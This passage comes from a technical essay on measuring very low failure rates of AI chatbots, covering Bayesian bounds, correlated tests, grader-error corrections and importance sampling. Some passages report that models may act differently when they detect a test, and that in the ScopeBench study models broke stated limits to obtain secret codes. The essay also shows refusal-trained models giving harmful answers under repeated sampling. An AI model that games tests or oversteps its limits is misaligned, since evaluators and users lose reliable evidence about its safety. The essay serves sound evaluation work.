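Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so a program that has run for any length of time without failing has a 50:50 chance of running at least that long again before it fails. An engineer who wants a 50:50 chance of a billion more hours without failure first has to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

A more favourable prior can reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have started with a belief of about 46% that it would last that long, so the test raised the probability by only about four percentage points.

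Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

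They also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to find and fix bugs, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line. In one program the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six recorded stages of bug removal. According to the fitted line, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the flight requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

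The other shortcut is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But the assumption of independence needs evidence too. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. A company that uses a second AI model to check the first has the same problem. If each misses one case in 1,000, the pair misses one in a million only if the second is no more likely to miss the cases the first missed than any others.

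The 1993 results apply less severely to chatbots in one respect, because a company can send a chatbot millions of prompts in parallel, whereas flight software has to be tested over hours of flight. Butler and Finelli recognised this exception. They calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough to check a system that receives one input a month. Three million prompts may be affordable, but the three billion needed for a bound of one in a billion are much less so. Somebody also has to decide which outputs are failures, which can take longer than producing the outputs. When failures are this rare, mislabelled outputs can easily outnumber real failures.

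One of Littlewood and Strigini's suggestions was to design critical systems so that they do not need extremely reliable software. They did not conclude that such systems should avoid software altogether. British guidelines for nuclear power at the time did not allow safety assessments to assume that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

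### Using prior evidence cautiously

Tests alone are so weak here that we also need other evidence, but few people can honestly state a complete prior. The airline's engineers might defend the statement "we are 90% confident that the chatbot fails on at most one message in 10,000", but they could hardly defend a precise probability for every rate above and below that.

Conservative Bayesian inference takes only the partial statement. Infinitely many priors agree with it, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim under test. Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst prior puts all its weight on just two rates. Call the engineers' target rate $\epsilon$, their confidence in having met it $\theta$, and the rate they want to claim $p$. After a clean test, the worst case places the probability $\theta$ at $\epsilon$, the highest rate that meets the target. It places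 the rest just above $p$, the lowest rate that makes the claim false and therefore the false case most likely to survive the test. After $n$ clean tests, the guaranteed confidence in the claim is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Suppose the airline wants to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, with a target of one in 10,000. The result depends heavily on how confident the engineers were before the test.

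| Confidence before the test that the target is met | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in the claim | Confidence after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 21% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 71% |
| 90% | 830 | 96% |

The rule of three requires about 3,000 tests. The cautious method requires a third as many when engineers have strong evidence from elsewhere, and almost twice as many when that evidence is weak. No number of failure-free tests can support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, because the worst case puts the full 90% probability at exactly that rate.

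Assuming a complete prior can greatly reduce the number of clean tests required, even when no evidence supports the prior's exact shape. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, begin with a uniform prior, under which 4,602 clean tests give a 99% probability that the next 46 uses will also be clean. They then keep only the probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rate, and calculate the worst case consistent with those probabilities. Reaching the same 99% then takes between 39,000 and 47,000 clean tests, depending on where they divide the ranges. The smooth shape of the uniform prior, for which nobody had any evidence, had therefore cut the number of tests by about nine tenths.

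The evidence behind a partial prior can include successful use of the same software elsewhere, detailed analysis of its code, and the quality of the process that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about evidence from the process. If a development method has succeeded nine times out of nine, and nothing else is known about it, the probability of success next time is $(9+1)/(9+2)$, or 91%. That is far from certainty, and this figure holds only if the new product is similar to the old ones. They knew of no way to measure that similarity.

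Code analysis is even harder to use for a learned system, because nobody can yet prove that its design is correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the simpler safety equipment around the learned part. The airline could add an ordinary program that compares every fare rule in a reply with the company's database and blocks any mismatch. Engineers can inspect and test such a program by conventional means. A mechanistic account of the network could also support a prior if it covered the parts that determine whether the failure happens.

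The method runs into the 1993 limit again when the reliability in question is very high. Salako and Muhammad accept that even partial priors must then strongly influence the result, and that it is still useful to find out when anyone can justify such priors.

### When 1,000 answers are not 1,000 tests

All these calculations assume independent tests. Suppose the airline used 100 different prompts and sampled ten answers to each. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, the nine extra answers per prompt add no information, and the rule of three gives $3/100$, or 3%. If every answer has the same chance of failing whatever the prompt, the 1,000 answers count as 1,000 tests, and the bound is 0.3%.

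Survey researchers handle the cases in between with a design effect, which measures how much grouping increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, which goes back to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. With $k$ answers per prompt, it is

$$D = 1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

Here $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. Dividing the number of answers by $D$ gives the effective sample size. If $\rho$ is 0.5 for the airline's prompts, then

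$$D = 1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5,$$

and the 1,000 answers are worth about 182 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of roughly 1.6%, five times the figure that the airline would get by ignoring the grouping.

Measured correlations between related test results vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, took 20 outputs per prompt and found a correlation of 0.258 between outputs from the same prompt. Its 2,400 outputs therefore gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, generates about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Models that got one question from a rule right tended to get the others right too, with an average correlation of 0.896. The benchmark gave as much information as about 130 independent questions, so the correct margin of error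 for a model scoring 75% was 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if every question is treated as independent.

The tester cannot estimate $\rho$ from a test with no failures, because answers that are all correct show no variation between prompts or within them. The airline can use a value from a similar test in which failures occurred or, more cautiously, count each prompt once. If the prompts came from a few templates or documents, it should count those instead. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that benchmarks often draw on only two to ten sources, and that the standard corrections understate the uncertainty when there are so few.

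Conservative Bayesian methods can also allow for dependence between tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that assuming independence is cautious while the number of tests is small. This gives little assurance about long runs without failures, and Salako and Muhammad report from related work that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result.

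### The questions asked and the questions that might have been

Repeated answers are still useful if the tester only wants to know about the prompts in the test. If the chatbot answers each of 100 prompts ten times without failing, and the repeated answers are independent, the upper bound on its average failure rate for those prompts is 0.3%, even if some prompts are harder than others. The safe bound for the wider population of customer messages is still 3%.

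This is the distinction mentioned earlier between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on similar questions in general, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formalised in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST as AI 800-3. In a simple version, let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between answers to the same question. With $q$ questions and $k$ answers to each, the variance of the estimated accuracy is

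$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{qk} \quad \text{for the fixed questions, and} \quad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{q} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{qk} \quad \text{for the wider population.}$$

More answers per question reduce only the terms with $k$ in them. The term $\sigma_b^2/q$ shrinks only when the tester adds questions.

Keller and colleagues tried several methods on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The common method averages the scores and calculates the error of that average from how much scores vary across questions. According to NIST, this gives valid intervals for the wider population of questions, but needlessly wide ones for the fixed set in the benchmark. Keller and colleagues obtained narrower intervals for the wider population with a generalised linear mixed model, which gives each question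 its own difficulty and estimates how difficulty varies across questions.

Their model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: Penguins in a Table, which asks about small tables of data, and Formal Fallacies, which asks whether arguments are logically valid. Repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the penguin task, but its questions differed more from one another. A tester with a fixed budget would therefore gain more from new questions on the penguin task than on the logic task.

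The mixed model relies on assumptions about the data, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. The tested models in these examples made enough mistakes for the researchers to check some of those assumptions. Researchers can't do this after a test with no mistakes, so a failure rate estimated with the mixed model would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape, especially at the difficult end.

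### Kinds of failure that have not appeared

A total count can also hide important differences between failures. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. If the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. A report should therefore list failures by kind, though some kinds may not have appeared yet.

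The standard answer comes from a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, known as Good-Turing estimation. Suppose the airline's 12 failures in 20,000 replies included five about refunds, three about baggage and two about pets. The other two, one about wheelchairs and one about unaccompanied children, each occurred once. The estimated probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of failures:

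$$\frac{2}{12} \approx 17\%.$$

We can treat each of the 12 failures as if it had come last. It would then have been a new kind of failure only if none of the other 11 were of the same kind, which is true of two of the 12. The estimated rate of new kinds of failure is therefore 2 in 20,000 replies, or 0.01%.

This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two such cases. It also depends on how finely the airline divides its failures. If staff treated every refund error as a different kind, seven kinds would appear once, and the estimate would rise to 58%. Labelling mistakes can also inflate the estimate by creating kinds that do not exist. If the test contains no failures, the estimate is zero, which is no more informative than the simple count.

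As Colombi and colleagues point out, the estimate also does not distinguish a large number of extremely rare kinds from a single kind that is fairly common and happened not to appear. They therefore study the highest rate that any unseen kind could have. If the airline has a list of $M$ possible kinds of failure and checks all of them in $n$ replies, a simple 95% bound is

$$\frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{n}.$$

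For one kind, this bound is the rule of three. For 50 kinds and 20,000 replies it is about 0.035%, more than twice the 0.015% that the airline would get by applying the rule of three to one unseen kind. The larger figure is necessary because a fairly common failure is much more likely to be missed by luck when there are 50 kinds than when there is one. All 50 kinds must be counted, including those that appeared in the test. Counting only the kinds that did not appear would make the bound wrong too often, because that count depends on the test results. When no failure of any kind occurs, the airline can avoid the adjustment, because the rule of three then limits the total failure rate and no single kind can exceed the total.

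The formula requires a complete list of kinds, and nobody has one for a chatbot. Colombi and colleagues prove that when the number of kinds may be unlimited, no useful bound can depend on the sample size alone. Their alternative bound uses the pattern of counts in the data and requires that the rates of all the kinds have a finite sum.

Good-Turing estimation can also be used to predict some of a language model's errors without testing the model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers facts with no pattern to learn, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of birthdays that occur once indicates how many never appeared, and the model can only guess those. The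 argument assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after that stage. It does not give the failure rate of a finished chatbot, which may have learned in further training to answer "I don't know".

### Errors that a larger sample does not reduce

Three million tests without a failure are of little use if the test messages don't represent the messages the system receives in use. Suppose 10% of the airline's real messages are in languages that the test left out. The test bounds the failure rate at one in a million, but only for the other 90%. If the chatbot invents fare rules in 1% of its replies in the missing languages, its overall failure rate is about 0.1%, a thousand times the reported bound. Testing more messages of the same kind would make the report more misleading, because the bound would fall while the overall rate stayed the same. Littlewood and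 Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

A chatbot may also treat a test as a different environment. Evaluation awareness is a model's classification of its situation as a test, whether or not that is correct. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that strategy. A million answers without a failure may then show little more than which strategy the model used.

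Reusing the test causes a different error. Suppose developers build 20 versions of a chatbot, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%, and run 1,000 fresh tests on each. Any one version has a 5% chance of a clean result. The chance that at least one comes out clean is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

If the developers release a version with no failures and report only its test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. But they had a 64% chance of finding such a version even though none had a true failure rate below 0.3%. Grote and colleagues call using the same data to choose a system and to measure it "double dipping". Their remedy is for developers to set aside a test set and use it only once, after they have finished choosing. The developers then cannot use those examples to build a better system.

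Repairing a failure and then repeating the same test is a common form of double dipping. The repaired chatbot will probably pass, since the developers used those same messages to fix it. Even with fresh tests, it is more cautious to assume that the repair changed nothing and to keep the old failure in the count, according to earlier work by Littlewood and Wright that Salako and Muhammad cite. In the example with the uniform prior, one failure then raises the total number of tests needed from 4,602 to 9,229.

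Outside testers can prevent models from being trained on test questions by keeping the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on data developers cannot see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But a developer who receives a score, changes the model and resubmits it is still using the hidden questions to choose the system, so the final score will tend to overstate the system's performance.

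## How grader errors distort low rates

People cannot read millions of chatbot replies, so developers usually have another language model decide which ones are failures, as OpenAI does for its pre-release forecasts. A person or model that labels outputs this way is a grader, and graders make mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 1,000 would flag about 20 of the airline's 20,000 replies even if all were correct, which is more than the 12 failures in the earlier example.

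### Sensitivity and false positives

A grader's sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is $r$, the sensitivity is $s$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the measured rate will on average be

$$m = s\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. In their example the true rate is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the false positive rate is 0.1%:

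$$m = 0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.0019.$$

Out of a million outputs, this grader flags 900 of the 1,000 failures and also 999 acceptable outputs. The measured failure rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate of 0.1%, and about half of the flagged outputs are acceptable.

False positives matter this much because nearly all the outputs are acceptable. If developers fixed nine tenths of the failures, the true rate would fall to 0.01%, but the measured rate would fall only to 0.11%. If they fixed every failure, the measured rate would still be 0.1%.

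Missed failures push the measured rate down. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel when the true rate is about 1%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above. A measured rate can be nearly right even when many individual labels are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether language models recommend items that exist in a catalogue. Its grader made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled, so the measured rate was off by four percentage points.

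### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$r = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the Pinterest example, it gives (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.1%, the true rate.

The correction changes low rates the most. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. The grader had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. With those figures, the formula turns a measured rate of 5% into about 2% but leaves a rate of 20% almost unchanged.

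Testers estimate the false positive rate from a sample, and a small error in that estimate can be as large as a low failure rate. Suppose the airline measures a failure rate of 0.19% with a grader whose sensitivity it knows to be 90%. Staff check 2,000 acceptable replies and find that the grader flagged two of them. The estimated false positive rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 0.36%. Correcting the measured rate with the lower end gives a true failure rate of about 0.2%, while the upper end gives a negative rate. The airline therefore knows only that its failure rate is between zero and about 0.2%.

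Dobi and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate, which shows where the trouble comes from:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat m) + \hat r^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat s) + (1-\hat r)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat f)}{(\hat s-\hat f)^2}.$$

When the failure rate is 0.1%, $\hat r^2$ is one in a million and $(1-\hat r)^2$ is almost 1, so the uncertainty in the false positive rate usually dominates. Pinterest therefore sizes its human checks to include enough acceptable items.

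Correcting a failure rate for grader error can produce an impossible result. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports four corrected rates for one of its catalogues, and three of them are below zero. One of the grader's two error rates for that catalogue was estimated from only three human labels.

### Prediction-powered correction

Prediction-powered inference corrects the measured rate without estimating sensitivity and the false positive rate separately. People label a random subset of the outputs, and the tester compares their failure rate on that subset, $h_{\text{sub}}$, with the grader's, $m_{\text{sub}}$. Subtracting the difference from the grader's rate on the other outputs gives

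$$\hat r = m - (m_{\text{sub}} - h_{\text{sub}}).$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this estimate has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate, provided the human-labelled outputs are a random subset. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the grader's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

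A grader can still save little human work when failures are rare. Suppose people label 100,000 random replies, a grader labels an unlimited number of others, and the true rate and error rates match those in the Pinterest example. The variance formulas then give the following margins of error.

| Method | 95% margin around a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.020 percentage points |
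| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.023 |
| Prediction-powered | ±0.021 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±0.015 |

With this grader, two of the three corrections are less precise than ignoring the grader. The third, the tuned version, is as precise as using about 1.7 times as many human labels without the grader. Reducing the grader's false positive rate to 0.01% would shrink the tuned version's margin of error to ±0.009 points, while raising its sensitivity to 100% would shrink the margin only to ±0.014 points.

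The human-labelled subset must be random, but a random subset contains so few failures that testers may be tempted to add more. If half of the human-labelled replies were failures, the untuned prediction-powered estimate would be 5.1% instead of 0.1%, because the failures that the grader misses would be far more common in the subset than in real use. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would still be right, because it uses separate error rates for failures and acceptable replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, found the same difference in simulations where models were more or less accurate on the human-labelled data than on the test data. But the Rogan-Gladen correction requires the grader to recognise failures equally well in both sets, and failures that testers add may be easier to recognise.

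### How the corrections performed in tests

Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Each simulated test had 1,000 graded answers and 200 more with human labels. Without a correction, the 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the grader's errors cancelled out. With the Rogan-Gladen correction and intervals that allowed for sampling error in both sets of answers, the intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

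The corrected intervals were also reliable on data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Lee and colleagues tried seven graders on this data, and the corrected estimate would not have had a lower variance than a count of the human labels for any of them. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for the grader, the corrected estimate could have a lower variance than the count.

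A developer may only need to show that the failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that makes the limit stricter when the grader's error rates are uncertain. In their simulations, the limit was 25%, people labelled 100 outputs and a grader labelled 10,000. The test kept the risk of approving an unsafe model at about 5%. It approved safe models more often than a test that used only the human labels, but only when the grader was accurate enough.

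Prediction-powered methods usually approved safe models even more often. All of them fell short of a hypothetical test that used the grader's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues call this shortfall the "oracle gap". They also warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, 100 human labels would usually include no failures, so nobody could estimate the grader's sensitivity from them.

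Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, tried to make better use of a small number of human labels. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates the failure rate and both grader error rates together, while keeping the error rates within ranges that are plausible given those labels. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Grouping outputs by the grader's confidence and treating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%.

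The gain comes with a risk of bias if the ranges are wrong. According to the analysis by Shen and colleagues, at a failure rate of $r$, a small error in the assumed false positive rate biases the result $(1-r)/r$ times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity, or 999 times as much when $r$ is 0.1%.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Developers often defend a grader by reporting how often it agrees with people. In the Pinterest example, the grader agrees with the correct label 99.89% of the time, which is slightly less than the 99.90% that a grader would achieve by never flagging anything.

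Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be zero for the useless grader. It would be 0.62 for the Pinterest grader, which researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement", even though that grader's measured rate is almost double the true one.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested comparisons of systems that used a grader's uncorrected scores. When the simulated systems were equally good, a sound test should have found a difference only 5% of the time. For pass/fail labels, false findings were less common at higher kappa, but at a kappa of 0.81 they still occurred about 37% of the time. For ratings on a scale, they were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A grader can agree closely with people overall and still be slightly biased towards one system, and in a large sample that bias is enough to look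 like a real difference.

Arawjo also found the problem in real data. Six language models scored the quality of 860 student essays on four topics. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, the average of the models' scores agreed with human scores with a kappa of 0.66. The models' scores differed between topics (p = 0.0002), which would normally count as strong evidence that essay quality differed too. But trained raters had scored all the essays, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). A prediction-powered version of the test, available in Arawjo's software package evalstats, also found no significant difference (p = 0.31).

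### Failures that the grader never flags

Developers can remove false positives with fairly little work by having people check every flagged output. In the Pinterest example, people would check 1,899 outputs out of a million and confirm 900 failures. Developers would then know that the failure rate is at least 0.09%, but they would still know nothing about the failures that the grader missed.

Suppose another system has 10,000 failures in a million outputs, and its grader also catches 900 of them and flags about 1,000 acceptable outputs. People checking the flagged outputs would find about 1,900 cases for each system, just under half of them real failures. But the first system's grader missed 100 failures, while the second's missed 9,100.

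To tell the two apart, people have to check some outputs that the grader did not flag. Even if they check 1,000 of these at random and find no failures, the rule of three implies that a million outputs could still contain up to about 3,000 missed failures, over three times as many as the grader in the Pinterest example caught.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case, a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot help here, because a measured rate of zero could mean either that there were no failures or that the check missed them all.

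The language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had categories only for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations or basket contents went under "brand voice". The software that decided whether a conversation passed did not use these scores and checked only for crashes and breaches of a few fixed rules. Evaluators therefore have to measure the sensitivity of the whole process that produces the count, including the scoring form and the software.

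*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) checked unflagged cases as well as flagged ones. Eight models attempted hacking tasks that were impossible to complete without breaking a stated limit, such as an instruction not to reassign a support ticket. In 227 of 1,440 runs, the model submitted a secret code that it could have obtained only by breaking the limit. A grader read the other 1,213 runs and flagged 331. An expert then labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs without seeing the grader's verdicts, and found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the unflagged ones.

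Caldwell and colleagues weighted these results to match all the runs that the grader read, and estimated the grader's sensitivity at 100% and its false positive rate at 9.5%. They then applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to those runs and added the violations that the secret codes had proved. This raised the estimated share of Claude Opus 4.8 runs that stayed within the limits from 70.0% to 77.4%.

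Both error rates are uncertain. Finding no violations in 50 unflagged runs is compatible with a violation rate as high as about 6%, or roughly 50 missed violations among the 882 unflagged runs. The false positive rate was also much higher, 34.6%, on an earlier set of 100 runs. The grader flagged 22.7% of the Opus runs it read, so correcting for a 34.6% false positive rate would have produced a negative violation rate for those runs.

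### What to report about the grader

A report should give the grader's exact model, version and instructions, along with its sensitivity and false positive rate. Readers also need the counts behind those rates to work out the margins of error. It helps to publish the measured and corrected rates side by side, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does.

Readers should also be able to see whether the grader's error rates apply to the outputs it graded. The grader in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* misgraded 2.3% of items from a film catalogue but 21.8% of items from Amazon's. In a checklist for researchers, Arawjo asks how they chose the outputs for human labelling and whether they kept those outputs separate from the ones they used to improve the grader, since reusing them would be another case of double dipping. The report should also say whether the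 people labelling could see the grader's verdict, because seeing it tends to pull their answers towards it.

Human labels contain errors too. On one of Pinterest's policies, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three reviewers had a false positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's. The single reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the acceptable items. The test set may have contained more borderline cases than ordinary traffic, but a reviewer who wrongly flagged 1.9% of acceptable items in ordinary traffic would report a failure rate of about 2% when the true rate was 0.1%. Reports of rates this low should include how many people checked each supposed failure and how they settled disagreements.

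## Experiments that make rare failures common enough to count

With ordinary testing, the airline would need about three million tests without a failure to show that its chatbot fails on fewer than one message in a million. It can use far fewer tests if it makes failures more common in the test and then corrects the estimated rate to account for this. Physicists have long studied rare events this way, and researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to language models.

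### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means drawing rare cases more often than they occur and giving each one less weight. Suppose messages about unaccompanied children make up 0.1% of the airline's traffic, and the chatbot gets 1% of them wrong and never fails on anything else. Its overall failure rate is then one in 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 messages would almost certainly contain no failures.

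The airline instead draws 1,000 messages so that half are about unaccompanied children. About five of those 500 replies will be wrong. These messages are 500 times as common in the test as in real traffic, so each failure counts as 1/500, or 0.002, of a failure. The estimated rate is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.002}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000},$$

which is correct. In general, if $P(x)$ is the share of real traffic that is of kind $x$ and $Q(x)$ is its share of the test, the estimate from $n$ test messages is

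$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the chatbot fails on message $i$ and 0 if it does not. The standard error in this example is about 45% of the failure rate. A random sample would need about 500,000 messages to do as well.

The same method works on the random variation in a model's answers to a single prompt. Testers can sample from an altered copy of the model that gives terrible answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy.

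### When the weights mislead

The estimate is wrong if the altered distribution leaves out some of the failures. Suppose the chatbot also fails on one in 50,000 other messages, which brings the true failure rate to about 3 in 100,000. If the airline tested only messages about unaccompanied children, it would still estimate about 1 in 100,000, however many it tested.

Including a few of the other messages removes this bias, so the estimate is right on average, but it can still be very unstable. In the half-and-half test, there is a 99% chance that the 500 other messages contain no failure, and the estimate is then about a third of the true rate. In the remaining 1% of tests, they contain a failure with a weight of about 2, a thousand times the weight of each of the other failures, and the estimate is about 67 times too high. The variance of the estimate is also a third higher than with a simple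 random sample of the same size.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. If a share $a$ of the test cases fail and the true rate is $r$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{r^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-a}{a} + \frac{\chi^2}{a}\right].$$

The first term shrinks as failures become more common in the test. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the test raises the probability of different failures. It is zero if the test makes every failure more likely by the same factor, as in the first example. In the second example, it is about 220.

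Uneven weights are especially a problem for long answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the weight of an answer is the product of the weights of its tokens. If an altered model makes each token of a 50-token answer 10% less likely than the original does, the answer's weight is $(1/0.9)^{50}$, or about 194.

The test results may not show the problem. Yang and colleagues point out that the altered distribution rarely produces the failures with the largest weights, so most samples contain none of them. The weights that do appear can then be reassuringly similar.

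### Searching inputs and extrapolating from activations

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), from the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the problem for language models. Wu and Hilton fed three small models, with one, two and four layers, random strings of a particular kind, such as hexadecimal digits or Spanish words. Each model scored every possible next token and always output the highest-scoring one. A "failure" meant outputting one chosen token.

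Wu and Hilton first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to measure how often it produced each token. They then picked 256 tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 model runs per token. With that few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always have missed the token entirely.

Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that lead to the chosen token. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, according to how much it tends to raise the chosen token's score. The other changes one token at a time while taking the whole input into account, so it can find combinations of tokens that have an effect only together.

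The other two methods use the model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. *Quadratic logit decomposition* collects the activations just before the output on ordinary random inputs. It splits each set into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the chosen token. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples give about four billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the chosen token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but the split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. A simpler baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score.

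Both search methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve did barely better than guessing the same rate for every token. The search method that adjusts tokens separately beat the one that considers whole inputs on the smaller models, but did worse on the larger ones.

Search can still fail completely even when the probability is easy to estimate another way. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. A search for an input that produces a given code would find nothing and give an estimate of zero, but the probability can be estimated by treating the codes as random. ARC therefore remains interested in methods that do not require an example of the failure, including methods that use no samples.

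### Ten thousand answers to the same request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's answers to a fixed prompt vary at random. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five models trained to refuse such requests. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and then 10,000 times with the usual random choice of tokens.

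| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column shows the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so its figures are much higher than the percentage of answers that were harmful. The ranking of the models also depends on the number of tries. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request had few tries, but to more requests when each had over about 1,000.

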